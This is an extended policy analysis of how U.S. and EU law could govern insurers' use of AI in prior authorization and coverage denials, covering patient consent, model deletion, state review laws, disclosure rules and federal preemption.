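EPIC wants patients to decide whether their de-identified records may be used to train AI. In its comments, it calls for "separate and explicit consent not included in the standard patient consent forms" that hospitals use at admission. In a summary published in March, EPIC (2026) instead says that any organisation that collects health data from an individual would need consent before de-identifying it to develop AI. Insurers get clinical notes mostly from clinics and hospitals, not from patients, so an insurer could argue that the second version does not cover it.

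EPIC's reason is that de-identification can fail. It cites research in which people could be re-identified from combined datasets, and a Google project in which staff overlooked patients' jewellery in chest X-rays. EPIC writes that the project exposed data to anyone with a search engine, but the headline of the news story it cites says Google "almost" made the X-rays public. Another Google partnership had problems with treatment dates and doctors' notes, which are also common in insurers' files.

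Requiring consent to use de-identified data would close the easiest way around HIPAA. On its own, however, the rule would give insurers a reason to leave patients' names in, because they would need consent to train on de-identified notes but could argue that they needed none to train on identifiable ones as part of their operations. EPIC avoids this problem by also recommending that training on health information be allowed only for research.

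Opponents argue that requiring consent distorts the data, and a Canadian stroke registry gives them good evidence. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu et al., 2004) reported that nurses enrolled 39% of eligible patients in the first phase and 51% in the second. Of those enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. The main obstacle was reaching patients or their families before the patients left hospital or died, rather than refusal.

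A model of nursing stays could go wrong in the same way. Patients with dementia or severe illness would be less likely to return a form, so the model would learn mostly from people who recovered quickly and would predict stays that are too short for the rest. Insurers' existing data are already biased, as the risk score that predicted cost showed, but an opt-in rule would add a bias against the patients who need the most care.

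Many people would also agree without reading. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy. In the terms, 98% missed a clause that required them to give up their first-born child. Patients may read a medical form more carefully because more is at stake, but they also sign such forms when they are ill or in a hurry. HIPAA generally forbids insurers to make coverage depend on an authorization. This protects people who refuse, but it doesn't help those who sign without noticing what they have authorized.

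An opt-out system would distort the data much less because most people keep the default. In England, roughly one patient in twenty has opted out of the health service's use of confidential records for research and planning. If American patients opted out at the same rate, an insurer with 500,000 old scan requests would keep about 475,000 of them. That is enough to train almost any model, so the insurer would lose very little control.

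A larger limitation of both systems is that consent determines whose records train the model, but not whose requests it scores. If the woman with back pain refused, the insurer would still run her request through a model trained on the records of people who agreed. HHS could make insurers honour such refusals, which would respect her wishes about her notes, but she would have no more influence than before over the model's objective, its cut-off or the decision on her scan.

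### Deleting models built on misused records

If an insurer or vendor unlawfully trains a model on people's records, an order to delete only the records lets it keep the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore required some companies to delete models as well. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. In 2022 it reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

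Federal law leaves most regulation of insurance to the states, so the FTC could use this remedy more easily against a vendor than against an insurer. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, Senator Cassidy's bill would give people a right to have their health data deleted within 30 days, but the right would apply to companies outside HIPAA. The right concerns the data a company holds about a person rather than a model trained on data from millions of people.

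Regulators also need a violation before they can order an insurer to delete a model. An insurer that trains a model for its own reviewers is probably conducting lawful operations, so regulators would have no reason to order deletion unless lawmakers first limited the purposes for which insurers may reuse records. Regulators would also have to find out what data the insurer used to train the model.

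A badly written deletion order would also be easy to undo. Suppose a model recommended decisions on 200,000 requests before regulators ordered its deletion. The insurer would still have the recommendations and the final decisions on file, and a new model trained on them would reproduce much of the old one's behaviour. The order would therefore have to bar training on the deleted model's output. If only 2,000 of 500,000 training records were unlawful, it would be fairer to require the company to retrain the model without them. Retraining is cheap for a simple scoring formula but can be expensive for a large language model.

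Deletion is also relevant to the objection that data limits favour companies that already have trained models. A ban on future training would let UnitedHealth keep nH Predict but stop a smaller insurer from building a similar tool.

The best-known evidence that privacy rules can favour large companies comes from another industry. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied websites after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. The sites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors within a week, but the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. The study is only suggestive for insurers, because a website choosing which suppliers to keep is different from an insurer deciding how to train a model.

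This objection applies to a ban on training alone, but much less to a ban on using any model trained on prohibited records that starts two or three years after enactment, because large insurers would then have to rebuild their systems too. Their advantage would shrink anyway as treatments and coverage rules changed. Small insurers can also now rent general language models that read notes well without training on any insurer's past decisions.

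### Europe's permits for secondary use

The European Union has taken a different approach in Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space to increase sharing. The regulation's stated aim, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), is "facilitating access to electronic health data" for patients' care and for secondary use, which includes research, policy-making and official statistics.

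In Europe, a company or researcher who wants pooled data for a secondary use must apply to a public health data access body. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the body gives permission only for specific purposes, and users work with the data in secure environments that do not reveal patients' identities. Patients will also have a right to opt out of secondary use. In the United States, an insurer decides for itself whether its reuse of a record counts as operations.

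Article 53 of the regulation lists the permitted purposes and Article 54 the prohibited ones. Article 54 bars users from making harmful decisions about a person or group based on their health data, including excluding people from an insurance contract or changing their premiums. Companies may apply for data, and Article 53 allows them to train and test algorithms, including AI systems, as part of health research. Cuatrecasas's description of Article 54 as a ban on commercial purposes, including advertising and some insurance uses, is therefore too broad.

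An insurer that applied for records of 500,000 nursing stays to build a tool for deciding when to stop paying would have to state that purpose, and the access body would have good grounds to refuse. But the insurer might argue that Article 54 concerns decisions about the people in the dataset, whereas its tool would only be trained on their records and would make decisions about new patients from those patients' own notes. TEHDAS2, a European expert project, has written non-binding guidance to help access bodies apply the two articles.

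The prohibitions also apply only to data that users obtain through this system. The GDPR instead governs the records that a European insurer already holds on its own members. It requires a specific legal ground for using health data and restricts reuse for purposes incompatible with the original one. American reformers who want to copy Europe's limits on reuse should therefore look mainly to the GDPR. The Health Data Space is a better model for giving researchers and smaller companies supervised access to pooled records, which would also partly answer the objection about large insurers' advantage.

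The regulation takes effect in stages, on dates given in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327)*.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | It begins to apply in general, though most practical duties start later |
| 26 March 2029 | Most rules on secondary use apply, including the prohibited uses; rules on using the first types of record in patients' care also apply |
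| 26 March 2031 | The rules on patients' care extend to further types of record, such as medical images and test results |

There will be no evidence on how access bodies treat insurers until 2029 at the earliest.

### Proposals to widen access

Federal agencies are mostly moving towards more sharing. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who heads HHS's civil rights office, said she was "convinced" that the November 2026 privacy rule would improve data sharing and care coordination. HHS's 2026 regulatory agenda, summarised by the law blog Inside Privacy (2026), also listed two rules that would change the requirements on information blocking. If those rules narrowed the exceptions, hospitals would have less room to refuse insurers' requests, but the agenda describes the rules only in general terms, so the effect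 could also be the opposite.

According to KFF, the Trump administration's AI framework asks Congress to make federal datasets available to "industry and academia" for training AI. The framework has no recommendations specific to health care, but Medicare claims are among the government's most valuable data for building coverage models. Giving all applicants access could help small companies compete with UnitedHealth. Without limits on how the data can be used, that access would also help them build stricter review tools.

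As introduced, Senator Cassidy's bill would have replaced the separate consent rules for federally protected addiction treatment records with HIPAA's ordinary rules, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. Insurers could then have received and reused those records much like other clinical notes. Alston & Bird's list of the provisions the committee removed does not include this one, so it may remain in the rewritten bill.

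Supporters of wider access argue that an insurer with less data will decide more slowly or make more mistakes. They are right when the missing data comes from the record of the patient whose request is under review. In tests by Seo and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, language models did much worse without the relevant clinical facts. A privacy rule that kept an insurer from seeing the note about a woman's weak left leg would delay her scan or cause a wrongful denial.

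The evidence that insurers need other patients' records is much weaker. The models in the Korean test applied written criteria fairly well without special training on insurers' files. Training on past decisions helped more in Gartner's study, but the task there was to predict reviewers' decisions, not to judge whether a patient meets the criteria. A limit on training would hinder insurers most in predicting denials and appeals, where their use of AI is hardest to justify.

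Lawmakers could give insurers fast access to the notes relevant to each decision and restrict how they use them. An insurer could use the notes to decide the request, handle an appeal, pay the bill, and test its system for errors, but not to train a model for other patients. The prior authorization interfaces due in January 2027 would make this easier to enforce, because the notes would arrive attached to a particular request, so the insurer could label them on receipt. KFF warns that these interfaces could otherwise let companies capture data to train new AI tools.

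Insurers would object that the rule stops them from learning from their own work. They could still learn from the tests and from appeal results, and openly revise their written criteria. They might also get records more easily, because hospitals would have less reason to fear how insurers reuse the notes.

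## Proposals to regulate the coverage decision

Most new state laws on insurers' AI regulate how insurers approve or deny requests and leave their data largely alone. Even with limits on reusing records, an insurer could still write strict criteria, set a high cut-off and have software recommend a denial based on the patient's own notes.

At least 15 states now have such laws. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary from a company that runs conferences for health plans, lists seven states that passed them in 2026 (Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington) and six with earlier laws (Arizona, California, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas). It also mentions a narrower Indiana law on billing codes, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota.

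The laws combine several types of rule that affect different parts of control. The table includes the most radical proposal, a ban on most prior authorization.

| Type of rule | Data | Objective | Cut-off | Place of use | Inspection and challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician must make denials | No change | No change | No change | Keeps software from issuing denials | A person must answer for each denial |
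| The patient's circumstances must count | Requires use of the patient's own record | Rules out group data alone | No change | No change | Gives patients a ground for appeal |
| Disclosure | No change | No change | No change | No change | Patients and doctors learn that the insurer uses AI |
| Regulator inspection | Regulator can examine it | Regulator can examine it | Regulator can examine it | Regulator can examine it | Strong for regulators, weak for patients |
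| Governance duties | Insurer documents it | Insurer documents it | Insurer documents it | Insurer documents it | Regulator can ask for the documents |
| Ban on most prior authorization | Insurers receive fewer notes before care | Moves to an independent reviewer | Moves to an independent reviewer | A public agency decides | Doctor can argue the case before any denial |

### A clinician must make the denial

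California has one of the strictest laws on coverage decisions. *California SB 1120* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. The insurer must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial.

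The law also bars an insurer from stopping care in progress until it has notified the treating provider and that provider has agreed to a care plan. If the 81-year-old man with the broken hip had been covered by a California commercial policy instead of a Medicare Advantage plan, his insurer could not have ended his coverage on day 17 without meeting these conditions.

The word "delay" could apply more broadly than the rest of the law. If software approves most scan requests in seconds but leaves low-scoring ones in a queue for four days, a patient could argue that the software delayed her care. The insurer would answer that the human review took the time, and that the law allows five business days for an ordinary request.

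Illinois has a similar rule. Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary, and the insurer may not rely solely on an automated process, according to KFF. The word "solely" makes this test much weaker than California's, which uses "in part". Nebraska's law also uses "solely", Mondaq reports, and Georgia, Iowa and Washington have similar tests. Under such a test, a denial that software recommends and a doctor signs after a glance is arguably lawful.

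An earlier draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred reviewers from using an automated system to "suggest, recommend" or "assist in making" a denial. The enacted version forbids them only to use one "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". An insurer can argue that a summary ending in a recommendation does not make any part of the decision, but a patient's lawyer could reply that a recommendation the doctor always follows makes most of it.

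These rules mostly forbid denying coverage without a doctor's review, which few insurers in the regulators' survey said they did or planned to do. Insurers that already send every denial to a doctor can keep using the same model, with the same objective and cut-off.

### How much does a human reviewer add?

The value of a clinician's signature depends on what the clinician reads before signing. California's law sets no minimum time for a review, although Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials within seconds. Reviewers may also lack the right expertise. In an American Medical Association survey cited by Garden-Monheit and Freer, only 16% of physicians who had discussed cases with insurers' reviewers said the reviewers were often or always qualified.

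Mello and colleagues call the problem the "toothless human-in-the-loop". They worry that an AI summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations. The reported naviHealth target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast would be an example of such pressure.

Research in medicine supports the worry about summaries. In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. The size of the effect may not carry over to insurance files, but the radiologists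 could see the original image, whereas an insurer's reviewer may see little besides the summary. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on insurers' reviewers.

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. In the back pain case, the nurse or doctor would have to look through the fax and might find the sentence about the weak left leg on page 31. They might also miss it, because people skim long files too, and a good language model could have pointed them to it. An insurer could get the benefits of both human review and AI search by having the reviewer read the file and record a provisional view before the software shows its findings.

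Mello and colleagues accept that thorough reviews will save less time. The cost looks manageable, though. If doctors spent 15 minutes on each of the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, the work would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 full-time doctors. At $200 an hour, that would cost $160 million, less than $5 a year per member of the programme. Doctors would also need time to review the requests they approve, but even three times that amount would be small compared with the cost of the disputed care.

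Regulators could test human review directly. An inspector could put 100 old files into an insurer's queue, each with a denial recommendation that independent clinicians had judged wrong. If reviewers rejected 90 of the recommendations, the human check would be working, but if they rejected only 15, the legal requirement for human review would be mostly a formality. None of the laws described here is known to require such a test.

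### The individual's circumstances must count

The most important rule of this type applies to Medicare Advantage. Under the 2023 regulations, an insurer may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm or software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. CMS illustrated the rule in February 2024 guidance with an example that closely resembles nH Predict. An insurer may use software to forecast how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but may not end coverage based on the forecast alone.

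For the man with the broken hip, a forecast of 16 days would therefore not justify ending coverage on day 17. The plan would have to look at his current condition, such as whether he can get out of bed safely. If it did not, he would have a clear argument on appeal. Under the rule, the plan could still use the forecast to schedule an early review.

California's version bars a tool from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar rule. These rules are weaker than they sound, because almost every predictive model combines group data with facts about the individual. nH Predict reportedly does this, so its owner could say that it considers individual circumstances, even though its forecast is still an average for similar people.

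Mello and colleagues also criticize the federal rules for not requiring insurers to have a process for ensuring compliance. CMS declined to add further AI safeguards to its rules for 2026, according to RISE, and the Trump administration did not finalize a 2024 proposal on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI.

Congress has come closer to acting on prior authorization in general. The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would require Medicare Advantage insurers to accept electronic requests and report their denial rates to the government. Medical Economics reports that the House Ways and Means Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in July 2026, and that it had 297 cosponsors in the House and 71 in the Senate. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, a reintroduced bill should have good prospects, but the denial rates would not show which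 denials involved AI.

### Telling patients and regulators that AI was involved

Utah's SB 319 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require insurers to tell the state, doctors and members when they use AI to review requests, and to publish their approval and denial statistics, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Insurers must also disclose their use of AI on their websites, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Anyone who denies a request must use independent medical judgement.

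A general notice tells the woman with back pain that her insurer uses AI somewhere in its reviews, but not necessarily that a model gave her request a low score. A notice about her own case would be much more useful, because she could then use her HIPAA right of access to ask for the score, if the insurer kept it in her file.

The Hawaii State Legislature's bill *Relating to the Patients' Bill of Rights* (2026) would have come closer to this. As introduced in January, it required insurers to notify the patient and the doctor in writing whenever an automated tool "materially contributed" to a denial. But it counted a contribution as material only if the insurer "relied primarily" on the tool. It also defined such tools as ones that work without a doctor or specialist nurse making the decision at the same time. An insurer whose doctors signed every denial could therefore have argued that it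 never had to send a notice. The bill does not appear in the lists of state laws enacted this year.

Reports to regulators could eventually show whether AI affects denials. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI or other software in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. Since June 2026, the state's insurance commissioner has also had authority to investigate significant increases in denials. Washington's new law requires annual reports on denials made with AI.

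With such data, a regulator could compare how often appeals overturn AI-assisted denials and other denials. The comparison could mislead, because insurers may give software the easy cases and people the hard ones. Insurers would also have a reason to describe a tool as "not used" when it only wrote the summary, so a common definition of "used" would matter as much as the duty to report.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws reduced denials, and most of the laws are too new for that. The evidence on the underlying problem is also weaker than some campaigners suggest. *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions*, a tracker from the advocacy group Public Citizen, states that AI has increased denials, but the public figures on Medicare Advantage cannot show this.

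### Inspection and governance duties

A regulator with the right to inspect a system can, in principle, examine all five parts of control. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may audit a review company's use of automated systems at any time. Unlike an appeal, an inspection could reveal which records trained the model, whether it predicts medical need or past approvals, and whether the insurer recently raised its cut-off.

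The power to inspect an insurer's system helps patients only if the regulator knows the system exists, has staff who can test the model, and orders a change. California makes inspection more routine by checking insurers' compliance with its review law during periodic on-site surveys, and it can impose a penalty for each violation.

More states have issued versions of the model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted on 4 December 2023 than have passed any single type of statute. NAIC (2026) lists these states. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, counted 24 in May 2025, plus four with related rules. KFF counted at least 25 in April 2026, so adoption has slowed.

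The bulletin applies existing insurance law to AI and does not create new rights for patients. It covers all kinds of state-regulated insurance and works in three steps:

1. The insurer adopts written policies on how it uses AI, with controls in proportion to the possible harm.
2. It tests its systems for errors and unfair discrimination, including systems that it buys from vendors.
3. When a regulator asks, it produces information on how it developed, tested and audited each system, and on the results.

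The approach suits a technology that changes quickly because a regulator does not have to name particular tools. Its weakness is that an insurer largely judges its own work. Mello and colleagues doubt that an insurer with 1,000 AI tools can meaningfully oversee them. Alabama's law adds some pressure by requiring a yearly certification on accuracy monitoring and safeguards against discrimination, although the certification can be as vague as an insurer's internal policy.

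The regulators' new examination tool may strengthen the bulletin. The twelve-state pilot was due to run until September 2026, according to *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* by Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues. A standard set of questions would let regulators compare insurers, although the comparisons would depend on accurate answers.

### Medical-device rules and the EU AI Act

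The software insurers use to review coverage largely falls outside U.S. medical-device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat patients, while insurers use this software to decide what to pay for. In 2016 Congress also excluded several kinds of administrative software, including programs for claims and benefit eligibility, from the definition of a device.

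KFF reports that some people want the FDA to review insurers' algorithms before use, as it reviews AI in medical devices. The agency could require developers to compare a model's recommendations with independent clinicians' judgements, which would expose a model that copies past denials. But the insurer could still set a strict cut-off for approval after the review. The FDA would also have to decide what to do each time the insurer changed its criteria.

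The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. A tool that decides whether to pay for a scan does neither, so a private insurer's review software probably falls outside this category. The Act's high-risk list also includes systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public benefits and services, including health care. That category would probably cover a European version of Medicare's WISeR trial.

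The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much. Patients could also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

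### Banning most prior authorization

Garden-Monheit and Freer argue that rules for reviewers leave the main problem in place, because the insurer still profits when it refuses care. Besides moving reviews from insurers' own companies to independent bodies, they would forbid prior authorization unless all of their other conditions are met. The main ones are:

- HHS or a state agency has found, in writing and on evidence, a pattern of fraud or overuse, or that the treatment is new, experimental or high-risk.
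- The independent body may use AI to approve requests but not to deny them.
- A board-certified doctor in the same specialty speaks to the patient's doctor before any denial.
- The body decides urgent requests within 24 hours and others within seven days, and a missed deadline counts as approval.
- Approval guarantees payment.

The woman with back pain would get her MRI without prior approval unless HHS had found that doctors overused such scans. The proposal would also restrict denials after treatment, since insurers could otherwise refuse to pay the bill. It would take more control from insurers than any of the state laws, because a public agency would decide which services need review and an independent body would apply the criteria.

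The main objection is cost. A 2023 report for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimated that ending prior authorization would raise premiums by 3.3% to 4.8%, or $43 billion to $63 billion a year. Garden-Monheit and Freer reply that the report ignores savings on paperwork and assumes that patients who are denied one treatment would not get another. They put doctors' paperwork costs at up to $32.7 billion a year. Saving that full amount would not cover even the low estimate, although insurers would also save money on reviews.

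A 2023 paper on Medicare drug plans found that prior authorization saved $86 per member a year, after allowing $10 for administration. Garden-Monheit and Freer consider $10 far too low. They may be right, but administration would have to cost $96 to cancel the saving. This comparison excludes any harm to patients' health, which the paper did not reliably measure.

Their comparison with traditional Medicare is less convincing. Medicare Advantage plans require far more prior authorization than traditional Medicare and still cost taxpayers 22% more per patient in 2024, largely because of how the government pays the plans, including higher payments for members with more recorded diagnoses. The gap therefore does not show that prior authorization fails to reduce spending on care. CMS's trials with ambulance trips and outpatient procedures suggest that prior authorization can reduce spending, at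 least for overused services.

The proposal keeps review for such services, so the dispute is about who has to prove that review is worthwhile. Doctors now have to ask for exceptions. A 2021 Texas law exempts doctors whose requests insurers usually approve, but only 3% of the state's clinicians qualify. Under the ban, a public agency would have to justify each requirement, which would protect patients better but could be slow when a new kind of fraud appears. The Doctor Knows Best Act, a bill in Congress that would ban prior authorization altogether, has made little progress.

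### Plans and denials that the rules miss

State laws generally do not apply to employers' self-funded plans. ERISA requires these plans to give every claim a "full and fair" review, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software does part of the work. Employers also have a legal duty to act in members' interests and monitor their contractors, but workers have had little success suing over health benefits on that basis.

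The Labor Department could do more under existing law. According to KFF, the department accused a large plan administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity for each one. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate members. The department could issue a rule requiring a clinician to read the relevant records before a medical denial as part of a full and fair review. The rule would extend the core of the state laws to millions of workers without an act of Congress, although employers and insurers would probably challenge it in court.

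When a private Medicaid plan denies a service, federal regulations require that "an individual" with appropriate expertise make the decision, but they do not mention AI. States can require more through their contracts, such as disclosure of any AI used in prior authorization. By May 2026, the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, which advises Congress, had issued draft recommendations on automation in prior authorization, but its recommendations do not bind CMS or the states.

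Most of the laws also cover only denials based on medical necessity. Software may still deny a claim without a clinician because the plan excludes the service, the clinic missed a deadline or a code is wrong. These denials are far more common. KFF's separate analysis of plans on the federal insurance marketplace found that insurers cited lack of medical necessity for only about 6% of the in-network claims they denied in 2023. It can also be unclear which type a denial is. When PxDx rejects a claim because the diagnosis does not match the procedure, Cigna could call it a coding decision, while the patient would say that the insurer had judged her test unnecessary.

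Some states have started to regulate insurers' coverage and payment decisions. Arizona requires a provider to review claims as well as prior authorization requests before an insurer denies them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Illinois and Indiana have passed laws on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. In Illinois, software may flag a bill, but from 2028 a person must make or review every decision to downcode it. The Illinois law excludes self-funded plans.

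### Will federal law override the states?

President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. The National Health Law Program points out in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, but its main concern is that states will weaken their laws to avoid a fight.

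The order objects to laws against "algorithmic discrimination" and asks for a list of laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. Utah's disclosure duties and Washington's ban on discriminatory tools are therefore more likely targets of the order than a rule that doctors must sign denials. The order's list of subjects that a federal law should leave to the states includes child safety and states' own use of AI, but not insurance.

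Colorado is the clearest case so far of a state retreating from AI regulation. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the state's broad AI law in April 2026, and legislators replaced the law in May. The new version largely exempts HIPAA-covered entities, including health insurers, but Colorado's separate law on utilization review still covers insurers. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline and had not published its list by mid-2026, according to Manatt Health.

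Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported in March that a lack of consensus could defeat the White House's request for Congress to override state AI laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's original act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

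Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not normally override a state law regulating insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal AI law that does not mention insurers might leave state utilization-review laws intact. Congress could still override those laws, but it would have to do so clearly.

The leading House bill poses little threat to state rules on insurers' use of AI. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep state rules for companies that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in June that an earlier draft of the framework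 would have ended the override of state law after three years. Trahan now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

That position will be stronger when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although President Trump could veto any resulting bill. The distinction between developers and users would still cause disputes in health insurance, because a large insurer can be both. An insurer that reviews requests with a model it trained could argue that a state's demand for an outside audit regulates it as a developer. A smaller insurer that rents the same kind of model could not make that argument.
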